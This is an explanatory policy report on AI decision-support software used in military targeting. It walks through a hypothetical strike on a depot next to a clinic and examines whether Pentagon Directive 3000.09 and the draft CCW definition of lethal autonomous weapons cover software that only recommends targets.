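# Military AI that recommends targets and the rules on autonomous weapons

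## How militaries use AI to find and recommend targets

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to work out what to attack. Software searches satellite images and drone video for vehicles and buildings, sifts phone records and intercepted messages, proposes people and places as targets, forecasts the harm a strike would do to civilians, and suggests which aircraft or gun to send. Such software is usually called a decision-support system, because it analyses data or makes recommendations to help a person decide on the use of force but does not itself fire a weapon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine, Israel and the United States among the countries that have adopted these systems and describes China as experimenting with them.

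Governments have argued for more than a decade over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets once someone has switched them on. Most of the rules they have written or drafted for those weapons do not cover software that only recommends targets.

### What counts as decision support

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a simple example of a rule-based system, a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Machine-learning systems instead derive their rules from large bodies of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output. Some systems describe a situation, some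 predict what will happen next, some recommend an action, and one product may do all three. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because software can weaken a human decision as easily as improve it.

A map display that only shows the positions units report, leaving interpretation to the viewer, falls outside the subject. Software that also hides some markers, labels a shape as a missile launcher or sorts markers by threat has begun to provide decision support, though there is no sharp line between the two. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use a stricter definition, which requires a system to take in many kinds of data, generate insights, let users build their own displays, share its knowledge base, connect to other military systems, and automate the steps that carry out a decision. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, built by Palantir,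 already performs that last function. After a human approves, it sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and landmines sometimes count as one. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a ship its operator chose. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use an example to show how autonomous weapons differ in practice from decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks unless something stops it, but if a decision-support system makes the same error, a person still has to believe it and act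 on it.

The same machine can move between these categories depending on its settings and orders. In manual mode, for example, the US Patriot air defence system detects and selects a target and the operator fires at it, while in automatic mode the system fires.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries organise this work as a targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's aims through finding, checking and striking a target to assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases, some of which can run at the same time. Militaries use deliberate targeting for targets that planners know about in advance, and dynamic targeting for those that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. In dynamic targeting, staff may strike with a less detailed picture of the target. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the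 process for planned air strikes takes 72 hours from guidance to execution and routinely covers hundreds of targets.

In phase 1, the commander sets objectives and priorities and decides who may approve what. Blanchard and Bruun call the use of AI at this level more an aspiration than a reality, though computer wargames may indirectly shape the objectives.

**Phase 2: target development.** Analysts study how the enemy's air defences or fuel supply work, pick out the parts whose loss would matter, and open an electronic folder on each candidate. The candidate then faces checks. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the object really is what the folder describes. This step is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. In validation, a board tests the candidate against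 the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Units then nominate targets, and staff rank the nominations for the commander. (Target nomination, in general, means putting a person or object forward as a candidate for attack.)

Militaries can use AI at nearly every point of this phase to fuse sensor data, detect objects, score people, and nominate and rank targets. There is a decent case for doing so. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have done most of this coordination in spreadsheets and slides, that versions of these files become inconsistent, and that the resulting errors can lead to civilian harm or strikes on friendly troops.

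In **phase 3, capabilities analysis**, specialists match weapons to targets, a job known as weaponeering, and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. AI can suggest a munition or improve the estimate by mapping nearby infrastructure. Under US doctrine, a casualty figure alone does not determine whether a strike goes ahead. If concern about collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

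In **phase 4, decision and assignment**, the commander approves, rejects or modifies the prioritised list, and planners assign aircraft, crews and munitions. Software can draft the schedule.

In phase 5, execution, units plan the mission, confirm the target's identity and strike. AI can help them track a moving target.

In **phase 6 (assessment)**, analysts judge what the strike achieved and whether to repeat it. Language models can help them read mission reports faster, and their findings inform the next target list.

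### Four techniques under one name

*Image classifiers* learn from labelled pictures. Given a new image, they return a label, a location and usually a confidence score. Somebody has to set the minimum score for a detection to reach an analyst. Classifiers are prone to fail when the scene differs meaningfully from the training data. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this weakness of AI in general among its main warnings to commanders. However, a person can often check a classifier's result by looking at the picture.

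*Scoring of people* offers no such picture. The best-documented early example is Skynet, a US National Security Agency program. As Nadibaidze and colleagues recount, it reportedly used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to analyse people's travel, contacts and visits, and gave everyone a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. It was probably only one part of how the agency identified targets. CSET distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about human behaviour, which lack good models and directly observed data.

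The problem is worse when targets are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are couriers, and that a model correctly flags 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the 90 couriers, so roughly 92 percent of the people it flags will be innocent.

*Optimisers* search for the best plan under a stated goal. A simple one scores each pairing of weapon and target by multiplying the target's value by the chance that the weapon destroys it. It then looks for the set of pairings with the highest total score that the available aircraft and fuel allow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think this part of air planning is ideally suited to AI and compare it to the routing software that parcel companies use. Civilian harm affects the plan only if someone has included it as a penalty or a limit.

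*Language models* draft summaries, orders and lists of options, and answer questions about the data. In the United States, they are now also used for targeting. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how commanders can use Anthropic's Claude, connected to Maven in late 2024, to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. An agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps with less prompting. An analysis from Fudan University describes Agent Network, a US project for campaign planning, battle management and decision support.

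Maven, a large platform, combines several of these techniques. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it takes in more than 179 data feeds. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a workflow, weighed the available assets and presented a commander with options.

### The basic law

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever tools an army uses. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stresses that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Three rules of international humanitarian law govern most targeting decisions.

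The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* notes that putting something on a target list does not make it lawful to attack.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for weighing the two, so somebody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

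The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible, before and during an attack, to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military.

### A depot beside a clinic

In a hypothetical case, the enemy may be repairing army trucks in a walled yard on the edge of a town. Eight months ago, a clinic moved into the yard's former parts store next door. At seven points in the process leading to a strike, a machine's output narrows what the people involved can see.

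1. **Detection.** A classifier sweeps the region's satellite images and marks 60 sites where it has found military vehicles with a confidence above 0.8. The yard is among them, at 0.86. The analyst opens those 60 and never sees the site that scored 0.79. The label "military truck" is also on her screen before she has looked at the trucks, some of which are civilian lorries of the same make.

2. **Fusion.** Software links the image to night traffic and to an intercepted call about spare parts, and titles the record "probable vehicle depot". The health ministry's notice of the clinic's new address sits in a database that the system does not take in. Nothing on the page shows that a source is missing.

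3. **Scoring.** A model compares the phones that visit the yard with those of known supply officers. Eleven score high. Two belong to the clinic's drivers, who buy fuel there, but the analyst gets the scores without the journeys behind them.

4. **Ranking.** The yard comes ninth of 240 candidates, and the team has time to study 40. The other 200 drop out of sight. Since the folder describes the yard as purely military, nobody asks for the optional vetting, and the validation board finds the folder in order.

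5. **Collateral damage estimate.** The tool takes its building data from the old records, in which the clinic is still a store, empty at night. It returns a figure close to zero. The arithmetic is correct. The low figure also keeps the case below the threshold at which more senior officials would have reviewed it.

6. **Weapon and aircraft.** An optimiser returns three plans, all for tonight. Watching the yard for a day first, or hitting the trucks on the road, is not among them, because nobody entered either as an option.

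7. **Briefing.** A language model cuts the folder to half a page. One analyst had noted a new door in the east wall and cars parked beside it. The note does not survive the cut.

The commander reads the half page, sees a validated target with a low estimate and an aircraft available, and approves.

All three legal rules applied well before that. Distinction depended on the label, the fused record and the scores, and proportionality on an estimate that included the wrong building. The feasible precaution was to check the east wall again, but nothing shown to the commander suggested doing so.

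The example is designed to go wrong. A tool that compares old images with new ones might have caught the door, and a wider set of feeds would have included the ministry's notice. Staff officers also narrow their commander's view without AI whenever they make a slide, but the commander can ask them what the slide leaves out. It is much harder to find out what a confidence threshold removed or what a feed that nobody connected would have shown. Outdated records are also a real problem. Defense One (2026) reports that US forces struck a girls' school in Iran that had once been part of the neighbouring military base, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

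### Before the moment of firing

The rules on autonomous weapons centre on the last step, specifically on whether a weapon, once active, selects and engages a target without a further human decision. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, has the same focus. The depot strike did involve further human decisions, because a commander approved it and a crew carried it out.

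Most of the work, however, comes earlier. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and much of the AI is now used in that part. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that the legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons while advisory software moved into the identification, selection and nomination of targets, where it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". How much of a gap this leaves depends on what the rules on autonomous weapons would have required in the depot case, had they applied.

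## What the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive covers

The US Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 as the 24-page *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed services, the commands and the defense agencies. Because it is not a statute, the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. It was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A month later President Trump ordered an update, which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks could signal a major change in policy.

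### What the text includes and leaves out

The directive governs the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, and unexploded ordnance. The seventh and last exclusion, paragraph 1.1.b(7), covers autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

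An earlier edition's list of exclusions, which appears in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue under *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has no such item. Adding it may have changed nothing, since the policy was always about weapon systems. But a program office could now cite that line to explain why its targeting software had not gone through the directive's procedures.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, told reporters that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add another requirement (DefenseScoop, 2023). The same reasoning would justify leaving out targeting software if other policies also govern it.

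The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, however, could easily be read as bringing the Maven Smart System and its competitors under the directive. A semi-autonomous system may engage only targets that an operator has selected, but it may by itself acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. Maven and its competitors do much of this every day.

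The definition's wording counts against this conclusion. It describes things that a *weapon system* can do without becoming autonomous, but it does not make everything that cues or prioritises targets a weapon system. Whether the directive covers targeting software therefore depends on the meaning of "weapon system", for which the directive refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms.

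### Is targeting software "related equipment"?

The dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel, and means of delivery and deployment" needed for self-sufficiency.

On a generous reading, targeting software fits the definition of a weapon system, which includes services and people as well as hardware. Artillery is of little use without target data, which Maven can send it directly. The military also uses the term loosely. The US Air Force designates its air operations center, a headquarters full of planners and computers, and the network that processes its intelligence imagery as weapon systems.

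The requirement of self-sufficiency suggests a narrower reading. A howitzer battery can fire on coordinates that someone reads out over a radio, so Maven is useful to it but not necessary. Software that ranks targets for a whole theatre of war is related to every weapon there only in a general way. If such a general connection were enough, weather forecasts and navigation satellites would also belong to weapon systems, and paragraph 1.1.b(7) would exclude almost nothing. Several of the directive's requirements also make sense only for something that fires. For example, a system must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and break them off or ask for more input if it cannot.

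Some members of Congress appear to share the narrower reading, since a House bill would create new guidelines for software that supports target development and weaponeering (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The narrower reading is better, but the Pentagon could adopt the broader one without changing the text. It is also unclear who would decide. The directive sets up a working group that advises, when a service asks, on whether a weapon system needs senior approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about which person or agency determines that a review is necessary.

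### Four cases

**Stand-alone software that ranks targets** runs in a headquarters, as in the case of the depot beside the clinic, and puts a ranked list on a screen. It has no weapon attached and sends nothing to one. Paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes it from the directive, however much the ranking influences what the force eventually hits.

If the same classifier runs on board an armed drone, it is part of a weapon system. It identifies potential targets and cues them to an operator, which are functions listed in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system. As long as the operator selects the target, the drone is semi-autonomous, and the directive covers both the drone and its classifier. Removing the missiles would leave the classifier's code and error rate unchanged, but the drone would become an unarmed platform, which paragraph 1.1.b(2) excludes even if the drone passes its detections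 to an armed aircraft flying beside it.

**Software that sends approved coordinates straight to a weapon** is the hardest of the four to classify. A guided missile that receives the coordinates is covered, because it homes in on a target that a person selected, but it is arguable whether the software is covered too. If a service treats the software and the missile as one combination, it is fairly natural to call the software related equipment, since the weapon receives its instructions through it. If the service treats them as two products with a data link between them, the software is not covered. The two often come from different companies under different contracts, which will make the second treatment seem the obvious one.

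The directive's glossary defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. An intelligence officer who approves a target in Maven is an operator only if Maven is part of a weapon system or counts as a platform, a word the directive uses for vehicles, ships and aircraft. If Maven is neither, then on a strict reading no operator selected the missile's target, unless the crew did so by accepting the coordinates. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. They seem to have pictured one person at one console who both picks the target and controls the weapon.

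The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. If one machine selects targets by listing them and another attacks them with no further human check, the two together are an autonomous weapon system, and senior officials would have to approve it.

A weapon that engages targets selected by software does not qualify as semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. This would hold even if a lawyer argued that the software is not a weapon and that the weapon itself does not select targets. Commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a system without new approval in a way that takes it outside its exemption from senior review. A unit that switched off human approval of targets during a war would breach that rule.

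A commander cannot make the targeting chain semi-autonomous by approving a category of targets in advance. A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, not a model of tank. But if the commander approves a list of 80 individual targets with one click, an operator has selected each one, so the chain is semi-autonomous. The directive does not require a minimum amount of time or evidence for that approval.

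The definition of semi-autonomous weapons also depends on intent, because it covers weapons "intended" to engage only selected targets. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that the military fields some weapons capable of autonomous action as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

### What excluded software escapes

Section 3 of the directive, on testing, requires developers to verify and validate hardware and software, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does its intended job. They must then test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. AI components must be shown to be robust. Changes made after the first round of operational testing require more tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. The organisation that owns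 the system must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. These duties apply whichever purchasing route a service uses, including the fast tracks through which the Pentagon often buys software.

The directive also requires that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the system's technology and data sources. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, give clear feedback on the state of the system, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and must keep reviewing training and tactics so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits. Lawyers must review each purchase or modification for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

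Several of these requirements are relevant to the depot case. An audit of data sources could have revealed that nobody had connected the health ministry's notices. Realistic testing might have shown how badly the collateral damage tool performed on old building records. Training might have taught the commander that an estimate close to zero can mean missing data. The interface rule is less certain to have helped, because feedback on "system status" could mean only a light showing that the software is running.

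Software outside the directive may still be tested. The department has a general instruction on test and evaluation that covers more than weapons. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg that makes Maven a program of record. That status gives Maven stable funding and would normally bring it under the ordinary rules for large purchases. But no rule specific to the use of force requires the department to test the excluded software against adaptive enemies or to show that the people in charge can exercise judgment.

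### What inclusion would add

If the Pentagon read the directive generously and treated Maven as part of a weapon system, the system would be semi-autonomous because people select the targets. Paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts semi-autonomous systems from senior review as long as they have no autonomous mode.

Senior review is the strictest check in the directive. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before it enters formal development. A second approval is required before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the legal review is complete,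 and that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way units use the system. The explicit requirement to monitor data inputs appears only in this review. It is the requirement most relevant to the clinic's outdated building record, but it would not apply to Maven if Maven is semi-autonomous.

Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles are also exempt from the review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report these waivers to Congress. The reports are a useful check on autonomous weapons, but they will not cover targeting software, which needs no waiver because it is not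 subject to the review.

It is hard to tell how often the review has stopped or changed anything. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023, a Pentagon official was asked whether any had done so since and declined to comment on individual systems. The military may have built no weapons that needed approval, categorized such weapons so as to avoid the review, or kept the reviews secret.

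Including Maven in the directive would still have some value, because the system would have to meet the testing, interface, training and legal requirements. Its managers would also have to document why it was exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector or a congressional committee could then request that record.

The directive's duties are designed to prevent "unintended engagements", which its glossary defines as attacks that hit people or things other than those the commander or operator meant to target, or that cause unacceptable collateral damage. A missile that veers off into a house is an example. Targeting software is most likely to cause a different error, which is misidentifying a target. Suppose a classifier labels a farmer's lorry as an army truck, the commander approves the strike, and the missile hits the lorry. The definition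 probably covers this too, because the commander meant to hit an army truck. But the weapon would pass a test of whether it strikes the object its operator chose. To catch the error, testers would have to compare the software's recommendations with what was actually on the ground, and the directive does not spell out such a test.

### The directive does not require a human in the loop

Three phrases describe the human role in military AI. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force, but a person oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions of the last two phrases.

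Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does and the Pentagon has encouraged the belief. When CNN asked about the rules on AI in war, an official replied that the department "maintains" in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities, but that phrase does not appear in the directive. The directive defines autonomous weapon systems to include both those an operator can only override and those that nobody supervises once they are active. It permits both kinds, subject to senior approval, and exempts some supervised weapons even from that. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted when the revision came out that the policy still did not forbid developing or deploying such weapons.

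The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", but the criteria for senior review offer a hint. Reviewers must check whether the design allows for such judgment in the planning and use of the weapon. A commander who decides when and where to release an autonomous weapon, knowing what it will look for, may therefore have exercised enough judgment before the weapon finds a target.

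The weapons policy does not require a human to approve every strike. It can allow an autonomous weapon with less human involvement at the moment of attack than a Maven user provides, but only after tests, legal review and approval by senior officials. People sometimes argue that advisory software needs no special rules because a human approves every strike, but that software may have gone through none of these checks.

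### Rules that reach advisory software anyway

The department's law of war program, set out in Directive 2311.01 of July 2020, applies to its personnel in any armed conflict, whatever tools they use. Commanders must comply with the law of war, and the services must report and investigate possible violations. The program also requires legal review of new weapons and weapon systems, but that duty depends on the same term that excludes targeting software from Directive 3000.09. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they can use AI.

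Targeting doctrine is more detailed. Besides the joint publication that describes the targeting cycle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have a manual on target development standards. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the manual's May 2016 edition, which explains in 230 pages how to identify and approve targets and warns that a lack of diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions". A separate instruction governs no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates. In the 2009 version that became public, analysts work through five levels of increasingly detailed analysis, and a strike that reaches the fifth requires a casualty estimate.

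All these procedures regulate the target rather than the tool that helps find it. A folder on a suspected depot must contain the same elements whether an analyst or a classifier found the yard. This safeguard catches errors that show up in the folder, but in the depot case the folder met the requirements. None of the procedures requires anyone to find out how often the classifier is wrong.

The five ethical principles for AI, which the department adopted in February 2020, come closer to regulating the tool. They cover its AI capabilities in general, in or out of weapons:

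- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources and methods are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
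- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

As written, the "traceable" and "reliable" principles would require of a target-ranking tool much of what Section 3 requires of a weapon. But the principles set out no procedure for enforcing this, and they name no official who must sign before the tool enters service.

### What survives in 2026

The law of war and the targeting manuals do not depend on AI policy, so they still apply if that policy changes. The ethical principles are more vulnerable to such changes. Directive 3000.09 includes them for weapons, but for advisory software they rest on a memorandum signed by a Secretary of Defense, which a later Secretary can withdraw.

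The AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 is much less supportive of responsible AI. It calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and directs officials to include terms allowing any lawful use in AI contracts. INSS's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine* (2026) describes an effort to integrate advanced algorithms into the core of military decision-making. In May, according to Fudan University, the department announced agreements with eight companies to run their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use". None of this formally repeals the 2020 principles, and in May Lyngaas still described them as guidelines on how officials can use AI. They probably remain in force, but with less influence than in 2020.

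At least one rule for tools like the one in the depot case has probably lapsed. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security under a presidential memorandum known as NSM-25. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw the estimates. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25. The framework presumably ended too, because it drew its authority from NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the new memorandum does call for fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear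 lines of accountability. The fact sheet doesn't attach a test to these broad aims for any particular use.

### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg saw internal documents and reported on them on June 25. The new edition remains unpublished, so the latest one outsiders can read is from 2018.

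Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Under the existing procedures a human operator starts each action, but the revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps while a human supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had taken years and drew on lessons from several operations. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine's description of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The post also quotes a warning in the doctrine against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an admission that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Wondrasek adds that the doctrine gives no ethical guidelines for these dilemmas.

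The quoted phrase does not establish Wondrasek's conclusion that commanders will now monitor strikes that AI initiates. In a targeting cycle, an "action" could be firing a missile, but it could also be opening a folder on a new candidate or sending a drone back for a second look. Amoussou's account mentions only certain steps in the process, and a defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee much the same in the spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions. AI is not making lethal decisions."

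On one reading of the doctrine, AI starts an attack and a person can only call it off. The directive would define such a system as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which senior officials must approve twice unless an exemption applies. On the other reading, AI starts every step up to the attack, but a person approves the attack itself. Hegseth's statement would then remain accurate, and the directive would not cover stand-alone software that prepared the strike.

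## International talks and other countries' rules

Like the Pentagon, diplomats in Geneva have had to work out what counts as an autonomous weapon system. They have spent years on this question in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention is a framework to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon. It has five protocols and 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

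### The expert group's definition

The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) in 2016. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft the contents of a treaty before states had agreed to have one. The Netherlands, as Chair, revised a single draft known as the rolling text, and the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

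Paragraph 25 of the report contains the latest working definition, which has no legal force. In substance, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with other technology so that together they can find, choose and lethally attack a target without the operator intervening. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition for several reasons.

The definition requires at least one weapon, since it describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together." Software that puts a ranked list on a headquarters screen, as in the case of the depot beside the clinic, contains no weapon. It could become a "technological component" if someone connected it to one, and the main uncertainty in the definition is how close that connection has to be.

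The definition requires a system to have all three abilities in the phrase "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Targeting software identifies candidates, and ranking them is close to selecting, but the software does not engage them. An earlier draft left out "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the Chair restored the word and added a subparagraph to address concerns that it would narrow the definition.

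The phrase **"in a way that results in loss of life"** concerns lethality more than autonomy. No one dies from a recommendation until a person acts on it. The phrase also excludes less than it seems to, because under the December 2025 draft a system that can kill stayed within the definition even if a force used it only to injure people or destroy objects.

If a commander must approve each target before anything fires, the weapon does not operate "without intervention by a human being operating the system." The phrase sets no standard for that intervention, so ten seconds of attention would count as intervention just as an hour would.

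Before the group adopted the text, the Chair read out how it understood the wording, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. A system falls within the definition if people give it a category of targets and it picks the individual objects itself. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have chosen it themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive draws nearly the same line but refers to an "operator", which leaves it unclear whether an intelligence officer who approves targets in the Maven Smart System counts. That officer does count under the statement read out in Geneva, so a missile that attacks only targets from an approved list appears to fall outside the definition, even if software wrote the whole list.

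The Geneva text is stricter than the directive on another point. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do. The Chair stressed that paragraph 25 depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. If an army links its targeting software directly to its artillery, and an administrator can turn off human approval, one could argue that the combined system is capable of attacking without human intervention, even if standing orders require that approval.

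*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reaches a similar conclusion from the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, but the new wording is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, an analytical engine processes the data and some available weapon fires, the roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Sari concludes that states may have to treat equipment that is not itself a weapon as part of one, and perhaps put it through a weapons review.

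The Chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, which weakens this reading. Even if Sari is right, the definition would cover targeting software only where it works with a weapon that can attack without human intervention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that an earlier version of the definition would not cover decision-support systems. It added that some people think the group's mandate, which refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, is broad enough for the group to discuss them.

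### What targeting software escapes

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a complete draft from December, sets out proposed safeguards, though the Chair revised it again before the group adopted its report. States would have to observe prohibitions that mostly restate the law of war, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. Before deployment, they should test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and commanders, and reduce bias in its data sets. They should also provide understandable interfaces and have procedures for investigating incidents.

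Limits on area and duration would mean little for software in a headquarters. Most of the other measures would suit it well.

The draft also calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. This precaution is sensible for people supervising autonomous weapons, but it matters more for decision-support software, which the definition leaves out, because a mistaken output from that software does no harm until somebody accepts it.

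### What the Review Conference decided

The expert group could only make recommendations, so the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the group's text. By early September, more than 70 states had backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

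ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by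 consensus, an instrument". Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the article's account of Russian and American motives comes from one side of the dispute, but its account of the outcome matches the ABC report.

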